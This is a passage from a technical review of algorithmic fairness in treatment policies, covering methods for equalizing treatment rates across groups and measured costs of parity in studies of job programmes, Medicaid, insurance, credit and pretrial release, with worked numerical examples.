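| Earnings in B | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 60,000 |

Offering a course to everyone earning less than 38,000 treats one person in A and four in B, whereas offering it to everyone with a rank below 0.4 treats two in each group.

Caseworkers would find a cut-off of "rank 0.4" hard to interpret, so Bearth and colleagues translate it back into the original units, separately for each group. Interpolating between the incomes of people with neighbouring ranks gives cut-offs of 46,000 in A and 28,000 in B. This makes the policy readable again, but it now explicitly depends on group membership, so someone who earns 30,000 gets a place in A but not in B.

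Features with few values need an extra step, because many people share a rank. If 40% of A and 60% of B have no degree, the method spreads these people at random over the ranks from 0 to 0.4 in A and from 0 to 0.6 in B. A cut-off at 0.3 then selects three quarters of the people without a degree in A and half of those in B. The translated policy must select among them at random, so two people with identical records may get different courses.

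Adjusting features one at a time guarantees equal rates only if the policy uses a single feature. Suppose that the two groups have the following members:

| | Young, low earnings | Young, high earnings | Old, low earnings | Old, high earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Group B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Half of each group is young and half has low earnings, so neither feature alone predicts a person's group, but the two together determine it. A policy that treats older people with low earnings treats nobody in A and half of B.

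A chained adjustment solves this in principle. It ranks people by earnings within their group, then by age among people in the same group with the same earnings. But every further feature divides the data into smaller cells, and Bearth and colleagues consider the resulting distributions too hard to estimate without strong assumptions. So they adjust each feature separately and then test whether the assignments are independent of the group. They also tried adjusting the estimated benefits of each course instead of the features. This keeps the policy readable but doesn't guarantee independence even with one feature, because the policy still uses the unadjusted data.

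### Learning a representation without the group

Frauen and colleagues adjust all the features together. A neural network turns a person's features X into a new set of numbers Φ(X), called a representation, which should help to predict the outcome but not the group. Training uses two further networks and three losses:

- The outcome loss is the squared error of a network that predicts the outcome from Φ(X). It rewards representations that keep useful information.
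- The sensitivity loss is the error of a network that predicts the group from Φ(X). Minimizing it makes this network as good as possible at detecting the group.
- The confusion loss is small when that network gives every group the same probability. It changes the representation, while the sensitivity loss changes only the network that predicts the group.

With two groups, the confusion loss for one person is

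−½ · (log q + log(1 − q)),

where q is the predicted probability of one of the groups. It is about 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 1.20 for a prediction of 90%. Training alternates between the network that detects the group and the representation that hides it. A weight γ sets how much the confusion loss counts relative to the outcome loss.

If the training worked, any policy that uses only Φ(X) has nearly equal treatment rates. In the simulated lending problem described earlier, the method reduced the parity gap from 24.2 points to between 2.1 and 2.4, and its policy value was within 0.02 of the best possible under action fairness. It can remove combinations of features that identify the group, which adjusting the ranks of each feature separately misses. However, even if one network cannot predict the group from Φ(X), a better network may be able to. The numbers in Φ(X) also have no meaning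 to a caseworker or an applicant.

### Turning the constraint into weights

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) changes what the learning algorithm optimizes and leaves the data as it is. The paper shows that training an ordinary classifier several times, with different weights on the training examples, can produce an accurate classifier with equal treatment rates. The classifier can be a decision tree, a neural network or any other kind that can be trained on weighted examples.

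The weights come from the charge λ on the parity gap. In the running example, the best λ is 0.2, so treating a member of A incurs a charge of 0.4 and treating a member of B earns a credit of 0.4. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1. For a member of A who succeeded, treatment then costs 0.4 and refusal costs 1. The algorithm should prefer treatment, and the difference of 0.6 is the weight of this example. The same calculation gives the other three weights:

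| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | treat, weight 0.6 | refuse, weight 1.4 |
| Group B | treat, weight 1.4 | refuse, weight 0.6 |

Among weak members of B, 30% succeed and 70% fail. The weight per person is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 in favour of treatment and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 against it, so the classifier's weighted error is the same whether it treats them or not. This matches the earlier result that the weak members of B are exactly at their cut-off.

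Nobody knows λ in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues find it by treating the problem as a game between a player who chooses the classifier and a player who chooses the charges. In each round, the algorithm trains the best classifier for the current charges, checks which groups' rates are too high or too low, and raises the corresponding charges. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing the average of their choices so far.

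The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. In the running example, the classifier treats only the 30 strong members of B if the charge is slightly lower, and all 100 members if it is slightly higher. Neither policy matches the 60 people treated in A. Using the first classifier with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7 treats 60 members of B on average. But an applicant who asks twice may get different answers, which could be hard to defend to someone who was refused.

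The tolerance in this method limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can exceed the tolerance. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods of this kind, warns that in the software library AIF360 the gap can reach twice the tolerance. This happens when two groups are equally large and one is above the overall rate by the full tolerance while the other is below it by the same amount. If one group has 90% of the population, the gap can be at most about 1.1 times the tolerance, because the overall rate is then close to that group's rate.

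The method handles equal error rates as well as equal treatment rates. It can't handle equal predictive value, because that criterion depends on outcomes among the people treated, and who is treated changes with each classifier.

### When people may decline the offer

A classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answer, but records of past treatment decisions don't show which decision was right for each person. Zhou (2024), in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combines the method of Agarwal and colleagues with a standard solution to this problem. Each person's label is the sign of their estimated treatment effect, and their weight in training is its size. Someone with an estimated effect of −0.3 is labelled as a person to refuse treatment, and has three times the weight of someone with an estimated effect of 0.1.

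The estimates can use a doubly robust score, which combines a model of outcomes with the weights for past treatment probabilities explained earlier. For a given action, the score is

model's prediction + (actual outcome − prediction) / (probability of the action),

where the second term applies only to people who received the action. The average score is correct in large samples if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are correct. Frauen and colleagues offer the same score as one of three options.

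Zhou is mainly interested in programmes that can recommend a treatment but cannot impose it. Equal rates of recommendation may lead to unequal rates of treatment. Suppose an office recommends a course to 45% of each group, and 80% of the people recommended in group A accept, but only 40% in group B. The course then reaches 36% of A and 18% of B. To bring B up to 36%, the office would have to recommend the course to 90% of B.

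The threshold rule needs only a small change. Let ρ be the amount by which a recommendation raises a person's chance of taking the treatment, and τ the effect of the treatment itself. A recommendation raises the expected outcome by ρτ and the expected rate of treatment by ρ. With equal rates of actual treatment as the constraint, the office should recommend the treatment to a member of A if

ρ · (τ − λ/w_A) > 0.

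If recommendations never discourage anyone from taking the treatment, the cut-off depends only on the treatment effect. This is no longer true when the office can send only a limited number of recommendations, because it should then give priority to people who respond to them.

Zhou's learning method has two stages, each using half of the data. The first stage produces a preliminary policy and an estimate of how much chance affects each group's measured rate under that policy. The second stage searches again among policies that perform about as well, using that estimate to set the tolerance for each group. This limits the gap in treatment rates more tightly than a worst-case margin, which would have to cover every policy the method might have chosen, including ones far from the best.

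Zhou applied the framework to text messages reminding people in San Francisco to renew their food benefits. Renewal requires an interview, and the people whose attendance the message increased most also tended to gain most from attending. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.68 among white recipients and 0.45 among nonwhite recipients. If the number of messages is limited, a policy that maximizes total benefits would therefore tend to favour white recipients. Almost all of this disparity came from differences in how people responded to the message. Zhou suggests better outreach might do more than a constraint on who gets a message.

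The second application concerns judges in Cook County, Illinois, who receive a recommendation on whether to release a defendant under electronic monitoring. A formula determines the recommendation, so similar defendants receive the same one, but judges' decisions about them vary. This variation makes it possible to estimate the effect of monitoring, and only the judges' response to a new recommendation needs extrapolation. Equal monitoring rates by race would substantially reduce the monitoring of nonwhite defendants, with little increase in the monitoring of white defendants or in total cost. However, the costs were arbitrary (100 for a missed court date and 20 for monitoring), and Zhou thinks unmeasured confounding is likely in these data.

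### Shifting the thresholds after learning

Cui and colleagues first estimate treatment effects without any fairness constraint. One neural network predicts outcomes with the treatment, another predicts them without it, and the difference is the estimated effect. The best policy has the group-specific cut-offs derived earlier, which leaves only the multiplier λ unknown. The parity gap can only fall as λ rises, so bisection will find the right value.

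In the earlier example, chances of success range evenly from 0.2 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups, the gap in treatment rates is 25 points. Raising A's cut-off and lowering B's by 0.01 narrows it by 2.5 points. If the tolerance is 5 points, the algorithm first tests a shift of 0.1, which closes the gap completely and is therefore larger than necessary. It then tests 0.05, which leaves 12.5 points, 0.075, which leaves 6.25, and 0.0875, which leaves about 3.1. Each step halves the remaining range, and the search settles on 0.08.

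In a real sample, the gap jumps slightly each time a person crosses the cut-off, so there may be no λ that gives exactly the required gap. Cui and colleagues replace the jumps with a smooth curve while searching for λ. They prove that the gap approaches the chosen tolerance as the sample grows and the smoothing shrinks. The effects need to be estimated only once, so a decision maker who wants a different tolerance only has to repeat the search, which takes seconds.

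Cui, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport Learning*, change the scores instead of the cut-offs. Their method starts with the decision scores from any learned policy, where a positive score means treatment. It then gives people at the same rank in different groups the same new score, using the weighted average described earlier for salaries. Suppose two equally large groups have median scores of 0.3 and −0.1. Both medians become 0.1, so the policy now treats the median person in both groups.

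If the scores are continuous treatment effects, the two methods lead to the same decisions. With the threshold method, the people exactly at the cut-off have an effect of λ/w_A in A and −λ/w_B in B. Since the treatment rates are equal, they also have the same rank. Their new score is therefore

w_A · λ/w_A − w_B · λ/w_B = 0,

which puts them at the cut-off of the transport method too. For other kinds of scores, the results may differ. Some learning methods produce scores whose sign indicates the best action but whose size does not measure the benefit, and averaging such scores could select the wrong treatment rate. *Optimal Transport Learning* gives an upper bound on the loss of value, which is proportional to the typical change in the scores (the root of the mean squared change).

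Matching the scores at every rank also keeps the rates equal if the cut-off changes later, for instance because an office's budget shrinks. If a decision maker wants only partial parity, the method mixes the old and new scores, with a weight that varies with each person's treatment effect.

### A comparison by simulation

Cui and colleagues compared their threshold method with the representation method of Frauen and colleagues and with a method by Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), which requires the estimated treatment effects themselves to satisfy parity. They simulated 2,000 people for learning and 1,000 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. The policy values are the average gains over treating nobody.

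| Method | Value, case 1 | Gap, case 1 | Value, case 2 | Gap, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted thresholds | 1.911 | 3.4 points | 0.742 | 3.3 points |
| Representation without the group | 1.625 | 2.7 points | 0.558 | 4.0 points |
| Effects forced to satisfy parity | 1.430 | 3.5 points | 0.652 | 12.1 points |

The remaining gaps in case 1 are similar and may be mostly due to chance. About 29% of the simulated people belong to the smaller group. In test samples of this size, a policy that treats exactly half of each group would show an average gap of about 2.8 points. The values differ much more. Compared with the threshold method, the value is 15% lower with the representation method and 25% lower with constrained effects.

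Cui and colleagues attribute this to where each method applies the constraint. Equal treatment rates restrict only the final decision. A method that removes all information about the group from the features, or makes the whole distribution of effects equal across groups, meets a stricter condition than necessary and may lose information that would have improved decisions.

That can't be the whole explanation for case 1. In this case, treatment helps members of one group exactly when their first feature is larger than their second. The effect is 2 higher in the other group, so some of its members benefit even when their first feature is slightly smaller. The simulation's formulas imply that the best policy with equal rates treats everyone in either group whose first feature is larger. This policy treats half of each group and has a value of about 1.92, compared with 1.94 for the best policy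 without the constraint. A representation that recorded only which feature is larger would be independent of the group and would allow the same policy. A suitable set of effects that satisfy parity would also allow it.

The rival methods lose value partly because of what they learn. Frauen and colleagues train their representation to predict the outcome, using a network that does not take the person's action as an input. In this simulation, a coin toss determines the action, and the two actions change the outcome by equal amounts in opposite directions. The average outcome is then the same for everyone, so the representation can minimize the outcome loss without keeping the features that determine the treatment effect. A representation trained to predict treatment effects might do considerably better. The method with constrained effects has to fit effects of every size, although the decision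 depends only on their sign.

The comparison is good evidence that estimating effects first and then applying the constraint to the decision is safer. The size of the advantage is specific to these simulations, which Cui and colleagues designed. The simulations also assigned treatment at random, so the results do not show how well the methods would work on biased records.

The tolerance works as intended when it is large enough to measure. In case 1, a tolerance of 10 points produced an average gap of 10.0 points and a value of 1.941. A tolerance of 2 points produced a gap of 3.8 points, close to that expected from chance alone, and a value of 1.919.

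### Why the attribute matters at decision time

To use shifted thresholds, the decision maker must know each person's group when making the decision. The same is true of the readable policy of Bearth and colleagues, which splits people first by sex and nationality. The methods of Agarwal and colleagues and of Frauen and colleagues can use each person's group during training and do without it afterwards. This seems attractive when a decision maker is not allowed to treat people differently by group, or does not want to.

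In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that methods that hide the group attribute from the policy often reintroduce it through proxies. They also prove that a policy without access to the attribute is less accurate than group-specific thresholds with the same treatment rates, unless both make the same decisions. If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough method will reconstruct it, and the policy will treat the groups differently while appearing not to use the attribute.

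If the features only partly reveal the group, the policy starts to treat members of the same group differently for irrelevant reasons. Suppose that 80% of A and 20% of B in the running example live in the north, everyone else lives in the south, and region has nothing to do with success. The policy's inputs include strength and region but not the group.

| | Strong, north | Strong, south | Weak, north | Weak, south |
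|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Group B | 6 | 24 | 14 | 56 |

The most accurate policy with equal rates treats all the strong applicants and 40 of the 64 weak applicants in the south. If those 40 are chosen by lot, they include on average 5 members of A and 35 members of B, which brings the total treated in each group to 65. Accuracy is 66.5%, compared with 68.5% for a policy that can see the group. A weak member of B now has a 62.5% chance of a place in the south and none in the north, although weak members of B are equally likely to succeed in either region.

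Lipton and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated hiring problem. Past employers hired based only on work experience, and women had less of it on average. The learned policy came close to equal hiring rates by favouring long hair, which was more common among women. Some short-haired women lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men got jobs they would otherwise have missed. Such methods also give a decision maker a reason to collect features that are useful only for predicting the group.

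Group-specific thresholds, by contrast, always select people with a higher predicted chance of success before others in their group. The decision maker can also require that no member of the disadvantaged group lose a place they would have had without the constraint. In the running example, the best policy with parity already meets this requirement.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that a university admissions policy without access to applicants' sex may equalize admission rates by favouring fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over fields like machine learning. Women who apply in machine learning are then worse off because of a rule meant to help women. The paper warns that the incentives created by such a policy could worsen the injustice it is meant to correct.

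A policy that does not use the attribute can therefore have exactly equal rates, but this usually lowers accuracy and creates arbitrary differences within groups. The rates can also become unequal when the population changes. If more members of B moved north, the policy in the example would no longer treat the groups at equal rates, even if their strength had not changed. Where the law forbids group-specific cut-offs, however, a decision maker may have no better option than proxies.

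### Several groups, repeated decisions and missing attributes

Most of the methods extend to more than two groups. Agarwal and colleagues add one constraint per group, and the confusion loss of Frauen and colleagues works for any number of groups. Bearth and colleagues rank people within four groups, and the transport method of Cui, Ji and colleagues allows any finite number. The threshold method of Cui and colleagues so far handles only two groups, because it uses bisection to find a single multiplier, and more groups require more than one. For exact parity with any number of groups, the decision maker can instead search for the best common treatment rate, a single number that determines each group's cut-off.

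More groups also mean fewer people in each, which makes ranks and thresholds less reliable. A policy with equal treatment rates in the training data may then have noticeably unequal rates among new applicants.

Much less is known about repeated decisions. All the methods described here learn a policy for a single decision, and equal rates in each decision do not guarantee equal access over time. Suppose a programme treats half of each group every year. In group A it chooses the same people both years, while in group B it chooses the other half in the second year. After two years, half of group A and all of group B have received the treatment. The decision maker would need to include past treatments in the constraint to prevent this.

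A policy may also need retraining because it changes the applicants. Zhou assumes that people will respond to new recommendations as they did to old ones, and therefore considers the method best suited to small changes in an existing policy.

All of these methods need some records of the sensitive attribute. A decision maker who lacks them might infer the group from something else, such as the region in the example above. The strong-only policy treats 54% of people in the north and 36% in the south, a gap of 18 points, while the true gap between A and B is 30 points. Equalizing the rates by region requires treating 18 weak applicants in the south, so that 54 people are treated in each half of the country. But on average this policy still treats about 62% of A and 46% of B, which leaves more than half of the original gap. The decision maker cannot detect this gap without at least a sample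 of people whose group is known.

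## Measured costs of equal treatment rates

On real records, requiring equal treatment rates reduces a policy's estimated value by anywhere from nothing to about a third. Researchers made all of these estimates by learning policies from past records and predicting what those policies would have achieved. No employment office, insurer or court put the policies into practice.

| Study | Decision | Groups | Value without parity | Value with parity | Loss |
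|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearth and colleagues | Job programme | Sex and nationality | 17.88 months of work | 17.88 months | none |
| Cui and colleagues | Free health care | Language | $982 less medical debt (gap of up to 30 points allowed) | $973 | 0.9% |
| Frauen and colleagues | Free health insurance | Sex | 0.137 | 0.130 | 5% |
| Bian and colleagues | Entrepreneurship training | Sex | 0.23 | 0.15 | 35% |
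| Bian and colleagues | Motor insurance risk label | Sex | −9.38 | −10.22 | 0.84 |

The percentages are not comparable because the studies measure value and parity differently. Bian and colleagues compare only people with the same covariates, so the policies they define as fair may still treat men and women at different overall rates.

### Swiss job programmes

Bearth and colleagues used records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. A policy could assign each person to one of five kinds of programme or to none. The outcome was the number of months in work during the 31 months after the programme began. The researchers used one part of the data to estimate the programmes' effects, another to learn policies, and the remaining 11,860 people to evaluate those policies.

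A decision tree that used age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree achieved 17.88 months of employment, with a Cramér's V of 0.266 between programme and group. Adjusting for parity reduced V to 0.077, and employment stayed at 17.88 months.

Both trees use only computer courses and vocational courses, which makes it possible to convert V into percentage points. If r is the overall share of people on vocational courses, the standard deviation of the four groups' shares is

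V · √(r(1 − r)).

This gives about 8.5 points before the adjustment and 3 points after it. Chance alone would produce a V of about 0.015 in a sample this large, so the adjusted policy is much closer to parity but hasn't reached it.

The cost is probably low because it hardly matters which of the two courses people take. Sending everyone to a computer course gives 17.87 months of work per person and exact parity. The best tree that could use sex and nationality reached 17.91 months, about one day more.

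Bearth and colleagues repeated the analysis for later periods, when the courses themselves no longer kept people out of work. More was then at stake in choosing the right course:

| Months counted | Everyone on a computer course | Tree using sex and nationality | Tree adjusted for parity | Share of the gain from targeting lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–31 | 17.873 | 17.909 | 17.882 | 75% |
| 13–24 | 7.734 | 7.795 | 7.776 | 31% |
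| 20–31 | 7.756 | 7.878 | 7.860 | 15% |

The last column compares the loss from parity with the unadjusted tree's advantage over assigning everyone the same course. All three losses are less than a day of work per person. The table of results gives no standard errors, and differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the 75% in particular means little.

A more flexible policy, which assigns each person to the programme with the highest estimated benefit for them without being limited to a readable tree, gives a better test. Its value was 18.17 months. Adjusting it for parity reduced V from 0.097 to 0.028 and the value to 18.15 months, which kept about 93% of the policy's advantage over assigning everyone to computer courses. That advantage is probably overstated, because the same estimates seem to have been used both to choose the programmes and to value the result.

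All of these policies put everyone in a programme, regardless of how many places there are. Only about a quarter of the unemployed people in the data took part in a programme, and 1.4% took a computer course. An office with few places would have to choose who gets any help, and requiring parity in that choice could worsen results by a quite different amount.

### Who gained and who lost in Switzerland

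Individual outcomes can change a lot even when the average does not. Bearth and colleagues compared each person's predicted months of work under the tree without sex and nationality with the prediction under the adjusted tree, then clustered people by the difference.

| Cluster | People | Average change in months | Women | Swiss | Average age | Average past earnings (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
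| Strong loss | 185 | −2.16 | 54% | 79% | 42 | 25,671 |
| Moderate loss | 392 | −1.00 | 58% | 59% | 42 | 27,756 |
| No change | 10,688 | 0.00 | 43% | 64% | 36 | 43,965 |
| Moderate gain | 399 | +0.93 | 52% | 65% | 42 | 27,246 |
| Strong gain | 196 | +1.97 | 58% | 73% | 43 | 28,049 |

About 5% of people lose and another 5% gain, and the average change in both groups is well over a month. The gains and losses almost cancel out.

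There is little sign here that parity moves benefits from one sex or nationality to another. Women make up about 57% of those who lose and 54% of those who gain, and Swiss citizens about 65% and 68%. Those who gain or lose differ more from everyone else than from each other. They are about six years older than the rest and earned much less before they became unemployed. As Bearth and colleagues point out, the adjustment mostly redistributes benefits among people with a weak position in the labour market.

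People with a strong loss and people with a strong gain differ more in place of residence than in sex or nationality. Big-city residents make up 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. An office that checked only its four protected combinations of sex and nationality would miss this difference.

Who gains from parity also depends on the policy it is compared with. If that policy already gives everyone the programme estimated to be best for them, nobody could gain from parity, and some people would lose.

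### Health insurance in Oregon

In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to give low-income, uninsured adults the chance to apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Two studies use data from this experiment to answer different questions.

Cui and colleagues looked for the policy that most reduces medical debt. They compared two groups, people whose materials were in English and people whose materials were not. The data covered 7,135 people and 24 covariates, including income, education and earlier emergency visits. A policy's value is the average predicted reduction in debt over everyone in the test data, counting zero for people the policy leaves untreated.

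| Gap allowed | Gap measured | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 27.1 points | $981.8 |
| 20 points | 19.2 points | $981.6 |
| 10 points | 11.4 points | $977.9 |
| 0 | 1.7 points | $972.9 |

Reducing the tolerance from 30 points to zero lowers the value by about $9 per person, or 0.9%. More than half of this loss comes from the last ten points, which fits the theoretical result that each further reduction in the gap loses more value. The values vary by about $44 between the five test samples, so the exact pattern is uncertain. The comparison does not include a policy with no limit, but the value barely changes above a tolerance of 20 points, so removing the limit would probably add little.

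They also equalized rates only within each of three income bands. Reducing the tolerance from 30 points to zero then lowered the value by 0.5%, from $992.6 to $987.6. In the test data, the average gap within the bands was still 6.6 points at zero tolerance, perhaps because each band contains fewer people.

These values are based on a neural network's predicted effects, not on debts observed under the policy. The lottery also doesn't fully remove confounding, because it determined who could apply for Medicaid, while the treatment in this analysis is receiving it. Lottery winners who completed the application may differ from those who did not.

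Frauen and colleagues looked for a policy that minimizes the total cost of a person's medical care. They compared men and women and used only five covariates besides gender. Their best unrestricted policy had a value of 0.137. With action fairness, the value fell to 0.130, a loss of about 5%. The standard deviations are 0.005 and 0.004, so the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

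Both sexes did worse under action fairness. The value fell from 0.101 to 0.093 for men and from 0.165 to 0.160 for women. This can happen because hiding gender gives the policy less information about each person. Adding max-min fairness raised the men's value to 0.100 but lowered the women's to 0.157.

The measure of parity in this experiment is the rank correlation between gender and the policy's probability of treatment, which fell from 0.129 to 0.015. This correlation can't be converted into a gap in treatment rates. If a policy treated every woman with probability 0.81 and every man with probability 0.80, the rank correlation would be perfect, although the gap would be only one percentage point.

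The two studies therefore can't show whether parity by sex costs more than parity by language. But Cui and colleagues also ran the method of Frauen and colleagues on their own version of the data, where it achieved a value of $961 with a gap of 2.0 points. That value is 1.2% lower than the one Cui and colleagues' own method achieved with a similar gap. So the choice of method made at least as much difference as the choice between a tolerance of 30 points and none.

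### Entrepreneurship training and motor insurance

Bian and colleagues report the largest loss among the policy-learning studies, using a small dataset of 335 North American undergraduates who had applied for entrepreneurship training. The outcome was whether they worked in the start-up sector immediately after the programme. The policy could use gender, interview score, earlier entrepreneurial activity and school rank.

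They measure unfairness in actions as the average squared difference between the admission probabilities of a woman and a man with the same covariates. If a policy makes only yes-or-no decisions, this is the share of applicants whose decision would change if only their recorded gender changed.

| Method | Value | Unfairness in actions | Unfairness in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
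| Action fairness alone | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness alone | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Balancing value and both kinds of fairness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In the table, one method designed for action fairness reached only 0.15, down from 0.23, while another kept 0.22 without exact fairness. The fall to 0.15 doesn't measure the loss that action fairness requires. Any policy that ignores gender has a score of zero for unfairness in actions, as does admitting nobody. The best policy that ignores gender must therefore be worth at least 0.15 if the method chose from the same set of policies, and it could be worth much more, but the comparison doesn't include it.

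The cost of equal treatment rates also depends on the number of places. When Bian and colleagues set no limit, the best policy was to admit everyone, which gives every group the same admission rate and loses no value. Fairness and value conflicted only when they capped admissions at 179, the number of students the programme had admitted.

Past admissions were fairly close to parity. The reported shares imply that the programme admitted 50 of 89 women and 129 of 246 men, or about 56% and 52%. A policy with a score of 0.68 would depend far more on gender than the programme's own decisions apparently did. With only 89 women in the data, chance differences can look like differences in effect, which would inflate the estimated benefit of the unconstrained policy and overstate the loss from parity.

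The second dataset covers 18,276 holders of Belgian motor insurance, 28% of them women. The action is to label a customer as low or high risk, and the value is the insurer's revenue. The highest-value policy had a value of −9.38 and a score of 0.33 for unfairness in actions. Pursuing action fairness alone lowered the value to −10.22 and unfairness in actions to 0. Balancing the three aims gave a value of −10.16 and a score of 0.03 for unfairness in actions. Compared with pursuing action fairness alone, balancing saved very little revenue but reduced unfairness in outcomes from 0.40 to 0.18.

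The data contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues simulated them from predicted claims and adjusted them for coverage plan and gender. Some of the advantage of using gender may therefore come from the simulation. They also define the customer's benefit as the negative of the insurer's revenue, so the 0.84 that the insurer loses under action fairness is a cost only to the insurer and an equal gain to its customers.

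### Pretrial release and credit

Two older studies reported much larger losses from parity and helped shape the view that these losses are large. In one, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County records to compare rules that detain 30% of defendants. They estimated that equal detention rates for Black and white defendants would have raised violent crime by released defendants by 9% compared with the rule that best protects public safety. About 17% of the people detained under equal rates would have been low-risk defendants whom the safety rule would release. Requiring equal rates only among defendants with similar prior convictions lowered these figures to 4% and 10%.

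Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, calculated a lender's profit under several rules, using US credit scores for four racial groups. As a share of the highest possible profit, the results were:

| Rule | Profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs chosen for profit | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
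| Equal treatment rates | 69.8% |

Parity is so expensive here partly because of what the study assumes about mistakes. Lending breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. If a repaid loan earns 18 units, a default must then lose 82. A borrower with a 62% chance of repaying produces an expected loss of

0.38 × 82 − 0.62 × 18 = 20 units,

which is more than the lender earns on a loan that is certain to be repaid. Extending credit to people well below the cut-off quickly uses up the profit on good loans, and refusing good borrowers in the other groups gives up profit as well.

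Zhou found a much more favourable result for electronic monitoring in Cook County, where equal rates by race added little to total cost. There was much less room to reduce the disparity between men and women, so a result for one sensitive attribute may not hold for another, even with the same action and data. This result doesn't contradict the one from Broward County, because the costs were arbitrary and the outcome was a missed court date rather than violent crime.

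### Comparisons across many datasets

Larger comparisons often find that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly, but the best-known ones do not test equal treatment rates. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each, an agency could help or inspect only a limited number of cases. Adjusting the selection to equalize true positive rates across groups hardly reduced the share of selected cases that needed attention.

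This result is good evidence against a general rule that fairness must greatly reduce accuracy. But equal true positive rates allow a group with more people in need to receive more help. Parity does not, so when need differs between groups, it can require changes that were not necessary in the study.

Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, evaluated thousands of models on several tables of personal data, using equal error rates as the fairness criterion. They found that taking the most accurate model and adjusting its thresholds for each group did at least as well as more elaborate methods. They attributed earlier contrary findings partly to comparisons of methods that started from different underlying models or met the criterion to different degrees.

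Estimates of how parity affects accuracy can also mislead when the fair method and the baseline use different models. If the fair method uses a better model, parity can appear to leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. If it uses a worse one, the accuracy lost to the weaker model looks like an effect of parity.

### Why the estimates differ

The Oregon data clearly show a loss caused by the method. When Cui and colleagues tested Kim and Zubizarreta's method, which constrains the estimated treatment effects, it achieved a value of only $708, compared with $973 for shifted thresholds, and left a larger gap. A researcher who tried only this method would have concluded that parity reduces the benefit by more than a quarter.

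The percentage loss also depends on the baseline. In Switzerland, the adjusted tree loses 0.027 months of work, less than a day, compared with the tree that uses sex and nationality. That loss is 0.15% of all months worked, including those people would have worked without any programme. It is 0.8% of the improvement over the caseworkers' assignments and 75% of the improvement over assigning everyone to a computer course. A decision maker needs the loss in natural units, such as days of work or dollars of debt, along with what a simple policy would achieve.

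Differences in method and baseline explain only part of the variation in measured losses. Parity loses little when nearly everyone would benefit from treatment and the policy can treat all of them. This was true of entrepreneurship training without a cap, and it would apply to the benefit reminders in San Francisco that Zhou studied. More reminders generally improved outcomes there, so an agency with enough money could send one to every recipient. When places are limited, the policy has to rank people, and the groups may differ in how many of their members rank highly. Even then, the loss is small if parity only requires swapping people close to the cut-off.

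Such easy exchanges run out sooner when groups' base rates are far apart. In the credit data, repayment rates differ widely between groups, so equal treatment rates require decisions far from the lender's preferred cut-off. In Broward County, the safety rule would detain a much larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants, so equalizing detention rates requires changing many decisions, including some where the predicted risk is clearly high or low.

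When an action changes the outcome, differences in treatment effects matter more than differences in base rates. For example, Swiss jobseekers may have very different chances of finding work but gain about as much from a computer course as from a vocational course. Equalizing course assignments across groups would then have little effect on how many of them find work.

An office considering parity can therefore learn more from its own records than from an average of published losses. It should estimate the best policy with and without parity, using the same model of effects and its actual limit on places. It should then test both policies on people whose records it did not use for learning. Repeating this for several tolerances would show whether most of the loss comes from closing the last few points of the gap, as it seems to in Oregon.

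## Biased records and effects over time

An office that compares policies on its own records learns how well each one matches the recorded outcomes, which may differ from the real ones. If the errors affect one group more than another, a policy with equal treatment rates can look less accurate than another policy when it is in fact more accurate. Today's policy also determines which outcomes the office will see next year, and it may change people's later prospects.

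### Errors in the recorded outcome

Decision makers often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they record a proxy, such as semester grades. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) says label bias occurs when the proxy depends on the sensitive attribute. Taken literally, this definition also covers real differences between groups, so decision makers need evidence from outside the records before calling a difference an error.

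Suppose a programme has 70 applicants from A and 30 from B, and half of each group is strong. Strong applicants succeed with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.2, but the records show half of B's successes as failures. Strong members of B then appear to succeed only 40% of the time.

| Policy | Accuracy on the records | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the records: strong members of A only | 78.5% | 71% |
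| Best on the records with parity: strong members of both groups | 75.5% | 80% |

An analyst who trusts these records would report that parity lowers accuracy by 3 points, but it really raises accuracy by 9.

### A physician who understates the benefit of care

Parity does not always fully correct the error caused by biased records. Cui and colleagues give the example of a programme that offers free medical care and measures its effect with a physician's health scores. Care raises a patient's score by 2(X − 3), where X is a feature with the same distribution in the majority and the minority. The best policy therefore treats everyone with X above 3. A biased physician understates the benefit for the minority and records it as 2(X − 4). A policy learned from these scores still treats members of the majority when X is above 3, but treats members of the minority only when X is above 4.

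Let p be the minority's share of the population. By the threshold rule derived earlier, the best policy with parity treats

- a member of the majority if 2(X − 3) > λ/(1 − p),
- a member of the minority if 2(X − 4) > −λ/p.

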